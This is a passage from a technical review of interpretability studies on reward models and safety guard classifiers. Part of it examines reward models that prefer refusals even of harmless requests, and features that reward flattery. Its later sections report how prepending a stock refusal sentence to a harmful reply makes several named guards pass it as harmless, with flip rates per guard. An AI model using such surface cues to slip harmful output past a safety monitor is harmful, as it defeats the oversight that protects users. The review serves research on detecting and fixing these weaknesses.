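where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features. Suppose a feature's activations add up to 800 in the preferred replies and 150 in the rejected ones, and $C$ is 150. The score is 650/1,100, or 0.59. The constant keeps rare features from ranking highly by chance. With totals of 8 and 0, a feature would score only 8/158, or 0.05, although it never appeared in a rejected reply.

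A feature can score high without being related to harm, because the totals aren't adjusted for length. If preferred replies had 1.5 times as many sentences as rejected ones, a feature that responded equally to every sentence could score up to 0.5/2.5, or 0.2.

GPT-4o then read passages that activated the top-ranked features and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with the highest rating. They also had people rate 500 randomly chosen features, and these ratings matched GPT-4o's for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than 2 points. This is good agreement about whether a feature concerns safety, but the top rating covers "unsafe content or refusal", so a feature that responds to harm and one that responds to an apology would both get a 5.

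The rating step was meant to remove features that separate preferred from rejected replies for reasons unrelated to safety. Removing them makes sense when compiling a list of safety features, but a researcher would need them to find out whether a harm score depends on surface cues. The discarded features might include the formatting features that Sun and colleagues switched off in other reward models. *SparseRM* (2025), which builds a reward model from a chat model's features, gives an idea of what an unfiltered list contains. Of its ten most prominent features for judging truthfulness, four directly concerned whether a statement was correct. Others responded to concluding remarks or to joking.

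The surviving features are also hard to interpret. Feature 1472 had the highest contrastive score, 0.59, and GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But a positive score means that the feature was more active in the replies that raters preferred, and its total activation in those replies was at least 3.9 times as high as in the rejected ones. Raters are unlikely to have preferred harmful material so consistently. The feature probably responds to harmful topics in replies that decline to go along with them, since refusals often mention what they refuse. If so, GPT-4o's description covers the topic of the replies but omits the refusal.

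Feature 11702 has the opposite problem. Shi and colleagues call it "harmful or unsafe content", and it was more active in rejected replies. But according to the human description, it responds to passages about avoiding violence and being respectful. A feature for cautious language could be more active in rejected replies if many of those replies were needless refusals. In one of the examples, the rejected reply refuses to give tips for a fight in a video game, and the preferred reply gives them.

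Shi and colleagues report that the features more active in preferred replies typically correspond to safe behaviour, such as refusing. Two of their examples suggest that these features respond to refusals whether or not the request is harmful. One user asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and another asked how to make an animated image from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. Raters preferred the helpful reply both times, but the safety features favoured the refusal. The first request is plainly harmless, so in that case the features tracked the refusal rather than the harmfulness of the request or the raters' preference.

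The evidence on insults is also mixed. A feature for disrespectful language clearly distinguished a reply full of insults from a polite refusal to write them. When both replies contained insults, raters preferred the milder one, but its safety score was worse. The feature may detect whether a reply is insulting but not how insulting it is.

### Retraining on reversed labels

To test whether the 32 features matter, Shi and colleagues used them to rank the training pairs, reversed the labels of the highest-ranked ones and trained new reward models on the altered data. They compared these models with others trained after reversing the same number of labels chosen in other ways. The table gives scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with 5% of the labels reversed.

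| How they chose the pairs | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 91.9 | 76.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| By the 32 features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Reversing the labels on about 5,100 training pairs cut the 1B model's safety score by more than 20 points and left its chat score intact. Reversing only 0.5% of the pairs, about 510, lowered the safety score to 83.1. The features therefore identified training pairs that strongly influence what a reward model learns about safety, and did so much better than GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings of the pairs.

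The result doesn't show what the features represent. A simple detector for pairs with a refusal on one side and a compliant answer on the other might pick many of the same pairs. Reversing the labels on those pairs would teach the new model to prefer compliance, which would hurt it on any benchmark where the right choice is usually a refusal. It would have been useful to also rank the pairs with a list of refusal phrases, and with the features that GPT-4o had rated as irrelevant. If those rankings hurt the new model as much, the features' safety-related names would add nothing to the explanation.

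The exact choice of features doesn't seem to matter much. With 16 features instead of 32, the 1B model's safety score fell to 70.3, and with 64 it fell to 65.7. An autoencoder trained only on web text gave a score of 73.8, which suggests that the useful features didn't come from fitting the autoencoder to the safety data.

Retraining on changed labels also doesn't test how the original model computes its scores, because it produces a new model and leaves the features in the old one unchanged. A feature could perfectly identify influential training pairs even if the original model never used it to compute a score.

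In a small test in the appendix, Shi and colleagues intervened on feature 3389, which responds to refusals and to passages that discourage violence, hate speech and misinformation. They multiplied its activation by five while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 ordinary chat pairs. The preferred replies' scores rose by an average of 1.04 points in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs.

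This is direct evidence that the model rewards something along that feature. The difference between the two groups is less informative. Ordinary chat replies rarely refuse anything or condemn violence, so the feature would usually be zero on them, and multiplying it by five would change nothing. Applying the same change to refusals of harmless requests would have been more informative. If those scores rose by a similar amount, the model would be rewarding refusal in general.

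The researchers also found that deleting the 4% of pairs ranked lowest by the features raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the 3B model. Shi and colleagues regard many of the deleted pairs as noise, and some probably were. In one low-scoring example, the preferred reply explains how to misuse someone's personal information and the rejected one advises against it.

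But the request about the story also has a low score, and its label is sensible. Pairs like that one teach a reward model that refusing isn't always better. Deleting them would remove the examples that separate harm from refusal. We can't tell from a single safety score whether the retrained models refuse harmless requests more often.

### Starting from the reward

An exploratory study from 2024 looked for any features that changed the score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, rather than starting with those that looked relevant to safety. The researchers trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features on six of the model's layers and took the 2,000 response pairs from HH-RLHF with the largest gaps between the two scores. They quickly estimated every feature's effect, then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time and measured how the score changed.

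Many of the influential features had little to do with harm. Web links lowered the score so much that an answer with an invented link scored lower than an unrelated fact about Paris. Repeated text also lowered the score. A polite exchange of thanks raised the score of a correct answer about the capital of France, and telling the user that they were right and the model was wrong raised scores considerably. The researchers wrote a reply that combined several of the rewarded features, and the reward model scored it highly.

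They reported little about refusing dangerous requests, but one finding is related. A feature that responds to "I don't know" reduced the score, and removing it raised the score of one preferred reply from 4.79 to 6.02. On a simple factual question, an admission of ignorance scored below a joke insulting the user's mother. The score wasn't tracking harm in that case, though perhaps the raters would have disliked an unhelpful answer to an easy question just as much.

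A reader of the study checked the training data for these phrases. In HH-RLHF, 940 comparisons have a web link only in the rejected reply and 199 have one only in the preferred reply, so the reply with the link lost 83% of the time. When only one reply contained "I don't know", it lost 58% of the time. Both cues therefore predicted the ratings, and links predicted them well. Language models of that period often invented links, and a rater who noticed would have had good reason to mark the reply down. Bai and colleagues saw their workers prefer broken links, but these counts suggest the opposite preference.

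The researchers removed features from the model while leaving the text alone, so their results show that the reward model used those features. The explanations were incomplete, however, because removing the relevant features usually closed only part of the gap between an inflated reply and an ordinary one, and features for famous names and films led to no successful edits. The model was also small and old, and the researchers looked only at comparisons with extreme score differences, so the findings may not generalize well to current reward models.

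### Features with known weights

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided the uncertainty about later layers by removing those layers. In their design, SARM, an autoencoder reads the activations at the middle of a Llama 3 model, and the scoring head sits directly on top of it. The score is a weighted sum of feature strengths:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

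SARM's autoencoder stayed fixed while the layers below it and the feature weights were trained on 80,000 ordinary preference pairs. Each feature's contribution to a score is its strength times its weight. No layer comes between the features and the score, so SARM's feature weights aren't affected by the mismatch Nadaf found between calculated contributions and the effects of swapping components.

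GPT-4o named SARM's features from the passages that activated them. The table describes some of the published examples.

| Name | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | Passages that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 | Warnings about getting caught, some of them encouraging the crime |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | References to card theft and to deleting evidence |
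| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | A bar joke about nationalities, advice on keeping a low profile, a flippant remark about dying |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | An offer to answer more questions, advice about sensitive data, a suggestion to discuss equality instead |
| General advice | +7.63 | A comparison of two books, a remark about well-organised code |
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | Solutions to mathematics problems, the same remark about code |

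Passages about crime lower the reward model's score, and passages about privacy and respect raise it, as one would hope. This is consistent with the score tracking either harm itself or ratings of harm. Some features, such as the one for harmful actions, also match their names well.

Other feature names fit their example passages poorly. The "ethical considerations" feature responds to an offer to answer more questions, a stock ending that has no ethical content but often closes refusals. If the feature mainly responds to the manner of a polite refusal, the model is rewarding a surface cue, and the feature's name is too flattering. None of the three passages for the "derogatory and offensive" feature directly insults the user, and the advice on keeping a low profile isn't offensive in tone. This feature may respond to a reckless or disreputable style, which would explain why it covers both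 jokes and crime.

GPT-4o nevertheless reported no significant deviations from the pattern for either feature. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features their method finds may not correspond to human concepts. They rated how consistent each feature's passages were, but a description written to cover a set of passages will usually seem to fit them. Predicting the feature's response to new passages, as Marks and colleagues describe, would be a stricter test.

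SARM also gives positive weights to calculation and general advice. Ordinary preference data favor competence as well as safety, and SARM adds both into one score. Ten units of "calculations and programming" raise the score by 0.0080, almost enough to offset ten units of "harmful actions and advice", which lower it by 0.0088. A low score can therefore mean that a reply is harmful or merely that it lacks technical content. The weights alone don't show which matters more in practice, since some features may typically be far more active than others.

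Zhang and colleagues also picked the feature with the highest contrastive score on a set of safety comparisons and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, scores for the preferred replies to safety requests rose clearly, while the distribution of scores for all other replies barely changed.

The feature thus affects the score mainly where it should, but the comparison group combines the rejected replies to safety requests with every reply on every other subject. A rise among the rejected safety replies could be hidden in such a large pool. And if most of the preferred safety replies are refusals, a feature for refusing would produce the same result as a feature for harmlessness.

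SARM's accuracy suggests that a reward model can judge safety without recognisable features. The largest version scored 91.3 on the benchmark's safety questions and 73.6 overall. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the safety score fell only to 88.9, while the overall score fell to 68.4. Training the autoencoder on every token, which they expected to produce less abstract features, raised the safety score to 92.9.

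### When other features decide a harmlessness comparison

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that the discarded features can affect judgements about harm. The researchers trained autoencoders on four reward models and took pairs from the harmlessness test set of HH-RLHF that each model had ranked correctly. They found wording changes that were meant to preserve the meaning but reversed the model's preference.

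A small classifier was then used to distinguish altered pairs from original ones. For paraphrases, its accuracy was 92% to 95% with the autoencoder's features but only 51% to 56% with the raw activations. The altered replies had activated a distinct set of features that were hard to detect in the raw activations. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so some of those features might respond to its writing style and play no part in the reversal.

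Suppressing features gives better evidence. The researchers suppressed the features whose activation had risen most in the altered replies. This restored the correct preference in 26% to 44% of the paraphrased pairs, depending on the model, so some of these features were helping to reverse the judgement. But the same change made the models wrong on 8% to 23% of the original pairs, and one model's accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 83.0% to 59.6%. The features apparently also help the models judge ordinary text, or the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the activations caused some of these errors.

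The reversals show that a reward model can rank a harmlessness pair correctly while depending on features that change with the phrasing. They came from a search for changes that would reverse each model's preference, so they don't measure how often ordinary rewording would do the same. One of the four models, Beaver-7B, had specific safety training but was about as vulnerable as the others.

Removing spurious features during training may also weaken useful ones. In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla studied reward models trained on safety data with a penalty that forces the network to discard information. They compared autoencoder features before and after the layer that does this compression. The features they classed as spurious disappeared, but the safety-relevant features also became weaker, and the compressed models did worse overall than standard ones on RewardBench. The safety-relevant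 features may have weakened because the two groups carry some of the same information, as would happen if a feature named for ethics also responded to a polite closing line.

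## Switching components off in reward models and classifiers

Researchers can also study a reward model or guard without sparse features, by switching off some of its parts and scoring the same texts again. The parts are usually attention heads, which move information from one token to another, or neurons, each of which produces a single number at each token. If a harm score changes, the model was using those parts. But it may have been using them for everything, so the change doesn't show that they are specific to harm.

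### Ablation, patching and general damage

The simplest ablation sets the chosen activations to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary value and can take a model far from its usual activations. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on harmless texts and 6 on harmful ones. Setting it to zero removes the difference but gives later layers a value they never normally receive. Mean ablation sets it to 5, which also removes the difference but keeps the neuron in its usual range.

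Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from its run on another text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends it over plain ablation because the experimenter can choose what differs between the two texts. For example, an experimenter could run a guard on a request to make a cake, save some of its activations and copy them into a run on a request to make a bomb. If the guard stops flagging the bomb request, the activations that were replaced were necessary for the verdict. Copying the same activations from the bomb run into the cake run tests whether they are sufficient to make the guard flag the cake request. Because the requests differ in both harm and wording, the activations found this way could represent the harm or just the word "bomb".

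If a model gives the same verdict after a component is ablated, that is weak evidence that the component was unused, because networks often have other components that can compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which found that other components made up for about 70% of what an ablated one had contributed.

A verdict that changes could be the result of general damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this on six tasks unrelated to safety, such as addition and science questions, in five language models. For each task they found the components that mattered most, set them to zero, and compared the loss with that from a random set of the same size and type:

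$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random}} - \text{acc}_{\text{chosen}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without a random set and 50% without the chosen set, the necessity is 20/80, or 0.25. Most of the chosen sets passed this test. But switching off heads and layer blocks chosen for a different task reduced accuracy nearly as much. With one selection method, accuracy on a task fell only 0.7 percentage points more when its own set was switched off than when the other tasks' sets were. For individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. Comparing a chosen set with a random one can therefore show that its components are important, but not what they are important for.

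Reward models add a complication, because damage to them can look like an improvement. They choose between two replies, so a model that has lost all relevant information will be right about half the time. If a model starts at 10% accuracy on some set of comparisons because it strongly prefers the wrong kind of reply, damage will raise its accuracy towards 50%.

An intervention can also produce the expected output for the wrong reason. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods pushed activations outside the range the model normally produces. They constructed examples in which such activations triggered a pathway the network doesn't ordinarily use, and the output still matched the experimenter's hypothesis. How often this happens in practice is disputed, according to *Right Answer,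 Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

### Reward models that nearly always prefer a refusal

Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF. They trained each of six small pretrained models, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, separately on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons and both together, with three random seeds for each. Small models let them adjust all the weights, which they considered important for interpreting the results.

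RewardBench contains pairs of replies to XSTest prompts. In 154 pairs, the request is harmful and the correct choice is the refusal. In the other 250, the request only sounds harmful and the correct choice is the reply that answers it. The table gives the average accuracy before and after the ablation described below.

| Trained on | Refusal correct, before | Refusal correct, after | Answer correct, before | Answer correct, after |
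|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 71.2% | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 27.5% | 91.4% | 70.1% |
| Both | 86.1% | 52.4% | 63.9% | 61.0% |

The harmlessness-only models preferred the refusal for nearly every request, harmful or not. A model that ignores harm and prefers the refusal with probability $p$ would get a share $p$ of the first group right and $1-p$ of the second, so its two accuracies would add up to 100% whatever $p$ is. The harmlessness-only models' accuracies add up to 104.4% and the helpfulness-only models' to 102.9%. On these pairs, both kinds of model therefore had almost no ability to distinguish requests that needed a refusal from those that didn't, though they differed greatly in how often they preferred the refusal.

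The models trained on both halves reached 150%, probably because refusals tend to win in one half and answers in the other, so a fixed preference for either would no longer fit the labels. These models used something about the request or its fit with the reply. They could still have relied on particular words, though the most obvious alarming words are unreliable cues because XSTest's harmless prompts contain them too.

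### Opposed neurons or a weaker model

Tanwar and Atanasova averaged each neuron's activation over the model's training comparisons and set the 10% of neurons with the highest averages to zero. In the harmlessness-only models, accuracy fell by 27 points where refusing was correct and rose by 27 points where answering was correct. In the helpfulness-only models, the changes went in the opposite directions. They conclude that these neurons promote the objective the model was trained on and suppress the opposing one.

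But all four of those figures moved towards 50%, as they would if the ablation had caused general damage. The rest of RewardBench shows the same pattern. It has 17 sets of paired comparisons, and the ablation moved 49 of the 51 average accuracies for the three kinds of model closer to 50%. Some of the sets test whether a reply follows an instruction and have little to do with refusing. On one of these, the harmlessness-only models fell from 74.3% to 62.3%. On another set, of everyday requests, they rose from 15.9% to 34.3%. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the scores of all replies bunched around zero, as one would expect if the ablation had weakened the whole scoring mechanism.

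Results differed greatly across the six pretrained models. The next table covers the harmlessness-only versions, including their accuracy on HH-RLHF's own harmlessness comparisons, averaged over the seeds.

| Pretrained model | HH-RLHF harmlessness | XSTest, refusal correct | XSTest, answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 72.1 → 68.0% | 99.4 → 98.7% | 3.2 → 4.7% |
| GPT-2 small | 70.3 → 62.3% | 97.8 → 94.6% | 6.7 → 14.9% |
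| SmolLM2 135M | 70.6 → 57.3% | 97.4 → 72.7% | 8.3 → 31.6% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 73.8 → 52.3% | 99.8 → 62.8% | 4.4 → 32.1% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.3 → 49.2% | 98.1 → 58.9% | 6.0 → 42.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 72.0 → 52.5% | 99.6 → 39.4% | 6.0 → 70.9% |

XSTest results shifted substantially only in models that also lost most of their above-chance accuracy on the comparisons they were trained to make. This is consistent with general damage to the models. It is also consistent, to some extent, with the researchers' account, because the models may decide harmlessness comparisons by preferring refusals. Removing that preference would then both shift the XSTest results and lower accuracy on the comparisons.

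After the ablation, GPT-2 medium went past 50% and preferred answers to refusals. Random scores wouldn't produce this preference, but a damaged model's scores aren't random. It still gives every reply a definite score, which may depend on whatever cue the ablation left intact. Refusals are usually short, so a leftover preference for longer replies would be enough to reverse the result.

The models trained on both halves offer a better test, because they could tell the two groups of requests apart before the ablation. On average, their accuracy fell by 34 points where refusing was correct and by 3 where answering was correct. The sum of the two accuracies fell from 150% to 113%, so the models lost most of their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. If the ablation had only removed a preference for refusals, accuracy should have risen where answering was correct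 as it fell where refusing was correct.

That average combines two kinds of result. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 fell from 98.1% and 68.1% to 48.1% and 48.8%, which is chance on both groups. Its accuracy on HH-RLHF also fell to 48.4%, so the ablation clearly damaged the model in general. GPT-2 large fell from 88.1% to 69.5% where refusing was correct but rose from 59.7% to 72.0% where answering was correct. The rise moved it further from chance, and the sum of the two accuracies fell only from 147.8% to 141.5%. GPT-2 small behaved similarly. In these two models, the ablation seems to have weakened a general preference for refusals while mostly sparing whatever the models used to recognise harmful requests. This is the study's clearest sign that the two can be separated inside a reward model, although it rests on two old, small networks.

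The researchers found that switching off their chosen neurons had a larger effect than switching off random ones. But they had chosen neurons for high activation, and setting a very active neuron to zero disturbs a network more than doing the same to a less active one. A fairer control would use equally active neurons, perhaps chosen using text unrelated to harm.

Mean ablation would have reduced this problem, but Tanwar and Atanasova tried and rejected it because the results varied too much between models. Under mean ablation, the harmlessness-only GPT-2 large scored 79.4% on its own comparisons, higher than when intact, while the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 fell to 22.1%, far below chance. Under zero ablation, the same two models scored 68.0% and 49.2%. Results that depend this much on the replacement value are weak evidence of what the neurons represent.

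### Neurons that both objectives use

About half of the neurons in the helpfulness or harmlessness set were in both, compared with 30% for randomly drawn sets that matched their proportions in each layer.

Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the difference as genuine sharing between the objectives. A simpler explanation is that each pair of models started from the same pretrained network. A neuron that was very active before the reward training would probably stay very active in both versions, whatever they had learned about harm. Measuring the overlap with the original network's most active neurons would show how much of the difference this explains. Li and Subramani's results also suggest caution, since unrelated tasks in their models shared many important components.

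Switching off the shared neurons in the models trained on both halves lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons found only in the harmlessness set lowered it by 1.2 and 0.8 points, respectively. Part of this difference may be due to the number of neurons switched off, because two sets of equal size with half of their union in common share twice as many neurons as either has to itself.

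Removing the harmlessness-only neurons had a small effect. Accuracy on XSTest fell from 87.3% to 82.3% where refusing was correct and rose from 62.3% to 68.5% where answering was correct. The second figure again moved away from chance, and the sum of the two stayed at about 150%. These neurons therefore seem to add a little to the score of refusals in general, correct or not.

The patching experiment is the best support for the researchers' account. They copied activations from a helpfulness-only model, and separately from a harmlessness-only model, into the model trained on both. For each task they recorded +1 if the two patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.5 for the shared neurons and +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. If every patch had some effect, an average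 of −0.5 means the two patches moved accuracy in opposite directions three times out of four.

General damage can explain the result for random neurons but not the result for the shared neurons, because two damaging patches should both push accuracy towards chance and therefore agree. The disagreement suggests that the shared neurons affect the score differently after the two kinds of training. On helpfulness tasks, however, the average was −0.04 for the shared neurons and +0.09 for random neurons, which is hardly a difference.

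The conflict may also have nothing to do with harm. Almost regardless of the request, one source model preferred refusals and the other preferred answers. Activations that carried only these two preferences would push in opposite directions on any test that compares refusing with answering.

### An empty cell in real training data

Refusals also affect safety classifiers, through the gap in the training data that the invented table of 1,000 replies illustrated. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this gap by counting the labels on replies to harmful requests in two real data sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training data for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict.

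| Label on the reply | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

None of the 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix is labeled harmful. A guard that flagged every reply that complies and passed every reply that refuses, whatever their content, would match 89% of the labels in WildGuardMix and 93% of those in GR-Train.

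The count covers replies that a rater or model classed as refusals, which isn't quite the same as replies that contain a refusal phrase. A reply that apologises and then gives the dangerous answer anyway could be labelled "complies", and Rao and colleagues had added compliant answers with caveats to WildGuardMix. So the data may include some harmful replies with refusal phrases. Searching the harmful replies for those phrases would show how many there are.

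### Adding a refusal to a harmful reply

Feng and colleagues then tested whether guards had learned the shortcut. They took the 282 replies in WildGuard's test set that carry the harmful label and added one short, stock refusal at the beginning of each. The request and the rest of the reply stayed the same, so the harm did too. They used three refusals, $p_1$ to $p_3$, and three control sentences of other kinds, such as an irrelevant fact. Their main measure is

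$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{282}\sum_{x} \max_{p}\, I_p(x),$$

where $I_p(x)$ is 1 if the guard flagged reply $x$ originally but passed it once sentence $p$ was there, and 0 otherwise. A reply counts if any of the three sentences flips the verdict. This inflates the figure, but it inflates the control figure in the same way.

| Guard | Training data | Flip rate, refusals | Flip rate, controls |
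|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
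| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The effect on WildGuard is larger than it looks, because the guard had flagged only 67.4% of the harmful replies before the edit. The refusals reversed about 56% of those correct verdicts. One of the three sentences was enough on its own to produce the whole figure. This is some of the most direct evidence in the field of a surface cue, because the edit was a short sentence, the harmful content stayed word for word the same, and the controls had almost no effect. No one collected new ratings of the edited replies, but careful raters would probably have changed their minds about a few at most.

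Several guards barely exceeded their controls, including the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which were only about 2 points higher. Training a guard therefore doesn't inevitably produce the shortcut. Smaller guards were generally more sensitive than larger ones from the same family. The refusals also had an effect when placed in the middle or at the end of replies. They had an effect on a second test set, from Aegis 2.0, as well, and the rates there were often higher.

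The two guards trained on Aegis data stayed closest to their controls. Feng and colleagues point out that Ghosh and colleagues had added 5,200 synthetic safe replies to Aegis 2.0, many of which explain a danger or suggest an alternative instead of bluntly refusing. These replies make the harmless label less dependent on refusal. They don't fill the empty cell, however, because none is meant to be harmful. Feng and colleagues don't give the counts for Aegis 2.0. The guards also differ in their pretrained models and training methods. Training the same pretrained model on WildGuardMix and on Aegis 2.0 would isolate the effect of the data.

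### More complete refusals and the refusal label

The effect grew as the inserted sentence came closer to a full refusal. In WildGuard, a fragment that only mentioned the request flipped no verdicts. A bare statement of inability flipped 4.6%, and the full sentence it came from flipped 21.4%. A bare apology flipped 7.1%, and an apology with a complete refusal flipped 37.7%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the guard responds to how fully the text expresses a refusal, not just to individual keywords.

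Their appendix suggests that familiar wording also matters. It reports flip rates in WildGuard ranging from 7.1% to 37.7% for six different sentences, all complete refusals. The researchers based the three main refusals on the most frequent ones in WildGuard's training data, so a more complete version was also a closer match to text that appeared many times in that data.

A guard might label a reply harmless because it first classifies the reply as a refusal. This can be checked in five of the nine guards, which also output a label for whether the reply refuses. In WildGuard, 61.6% of the flips from harmful to harmless came with a change in that label from compliance to refusal, compared with 18.6% in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. In all five guards, a change in one label made a change in the other more likely, but the guards labelled many replies harmless while still labelling them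 compliant.

The final refusal label therefore can't be a necessary step toward the harm verdict. An internal refusal signal might still be responsible, if it grew strong enough to change one label but not the other. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes a similar separation in guards that explain their decisions. Tracing which attention heads mattered suggested that the written explanation and the verdict rely on partly different heads.

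### Masking the shortcut

Feng and colleagues next looked for the components behind the shortcut in seven of the guards, leaving out the two trained on Aegis data. They left the guard's weights alone and gave each attention head and neuron a gate $m$, which is 1 if the component stays on and 0 if it goes off. The gates divide the guard into two parts. One part contains the components with $m=1$, and the complementary part contains those with $m=0$. Training chooses the gates to reduce

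$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}(m) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{shortcut}}(1-m) + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

For most of the guards, the first term rewards the part that stays on for reproducing the original guard's outputs on 150 unedited replies, half refusals and half compliant. The second rewards the other part for reproducing the original guard's wrong verdicts on up to 300 harmful replies with an added refusal. The third keeps this other part small. After training, the researchers permanently switch it off. It contained between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

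The average flip rate on WildGuard's test set fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The average F1 score for harmful replies hardly changed, from 75.3 to 75.0. In the five guards with a refusal label, the F1 score for recognising real refusals went from 87.1 to 86.6. The gates were trained only on refusals at the beginning of a reply, but the flip rate also fell for refusals in the middle, from 7.7% to 2.3%, and at the end, from 12.2% to 2.8%. On BeaverTails, which was not used in training, the average flip rate fell from 17.0% to 4.0%.

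General damage can't account for this, because a damaged guard would have lost accuracy on the unedited replies. The researchers did damage WildGuard in another test, where they allowed its gates to switch off neurons but not attention heads. The flip rate fell to zero, but only because the guard now flagged so little that it had few correct verdicts left to flip. Its F1 score dropped from 75.9 to 41.6, and it detected only 30% of the harmful replies.

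A less obvious possibility is that the masked guards flag more text overall. All the shortcut examples end in the verdict "harmless", so the complementary part could do well on them by collecting components that favour that verdict for any text. Switching these off would make the guard more likely to flag any text, and fewer replies would then drop below its threshold when someone added a refusal. We can test this idea with the next table, where the precision figures are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

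| Guard | Flip rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7 → 2.9% | 67 → 72% | 87 → 81% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7 → 11.7% | 74 → 77% | 83 → 76% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0 → 8.5% | 76 → 78% | 84 → 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1 → 0.4% | 64 → 77% | 70 → 56% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4 → 0.4% | 62 → 77% | 83 → 71% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9 → 0.4% | 77 → 73% | 76 → 73% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0 → 0.0% | 81 → 82% | 77 → 76% |

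Both versions of Llama Guard 3 caught many more harmful replies but also raised many more false alarms, so their lower flip rates may be weak evidence about refusals. In contrast, the Qwen guards' recall stayed about the same or fell, and their flips almost disappeared. WildGuard lies in between, but its 6-point drop in precision seems too small to explain such a large fall in its flip rate. To check, one could lower the original guard's threshold until it flagged as many replies as the masked one, then measure the flips again. Another useful control, which Feng and colleagues don't report, would be to switch off random sets of components of the same size.

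### A harm signal apart from the refusal cue

The masked WildGuard detected 72% of harmful replies, and adding a refusal reversed its verdict on only 2.9%. The remaining components must therefore respond to some signal in the harmful reply other than the absence of a refusal phrase. In most of the guards, this signal was present before the masking, since the remaining components received no training on how to treat a harmful reply that contains a refusal. The shortcut had been overriding this signal, which could produce the right verdict without it. The GuardReasoner models were an exception, and their flip rates fell the least.

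After the masking, the guards also still recognised real refusals, while added refusals affected their harm verdicts less. Recognising a refusal and treating it as proof of harmlessness therefore depend on partly different components, which agrees with the separate directions for harm and refusal in chat models. The separation is incomplete, because the masking also reduced how often an added refusal changed the refusal label from compliance to refusal, from 25.3% to 7.7% on average. That may be an improvement, since a harmful answer with one stock refusal sentence in front of it isn't really a refusal.

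It is still unclear what the remaining signal represents. Feng and colleagues varied only one cue, so the masked guards could be relying on others, such as alarming vocabulary or the topic of the request. The study's harm labels are also ratings, so a guard that only predicted raters' verdicts would pass all of these tests.

The signal left after masking could also be compliance itself. In WildGuardMix, 78% of the replies that comply with a harmful request are labeled harmful, so a guard could do well by checking whether the reply gives the user what they asked for. The other 2,294 complying replies are labeled harmless. Reporting the original and masked guards' accuracy separately on test replies of this kind would show whether the remaining signal depends on the reply's content or only on whether it complies.

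## Shifting activations and retraining: blunt wording read as harm

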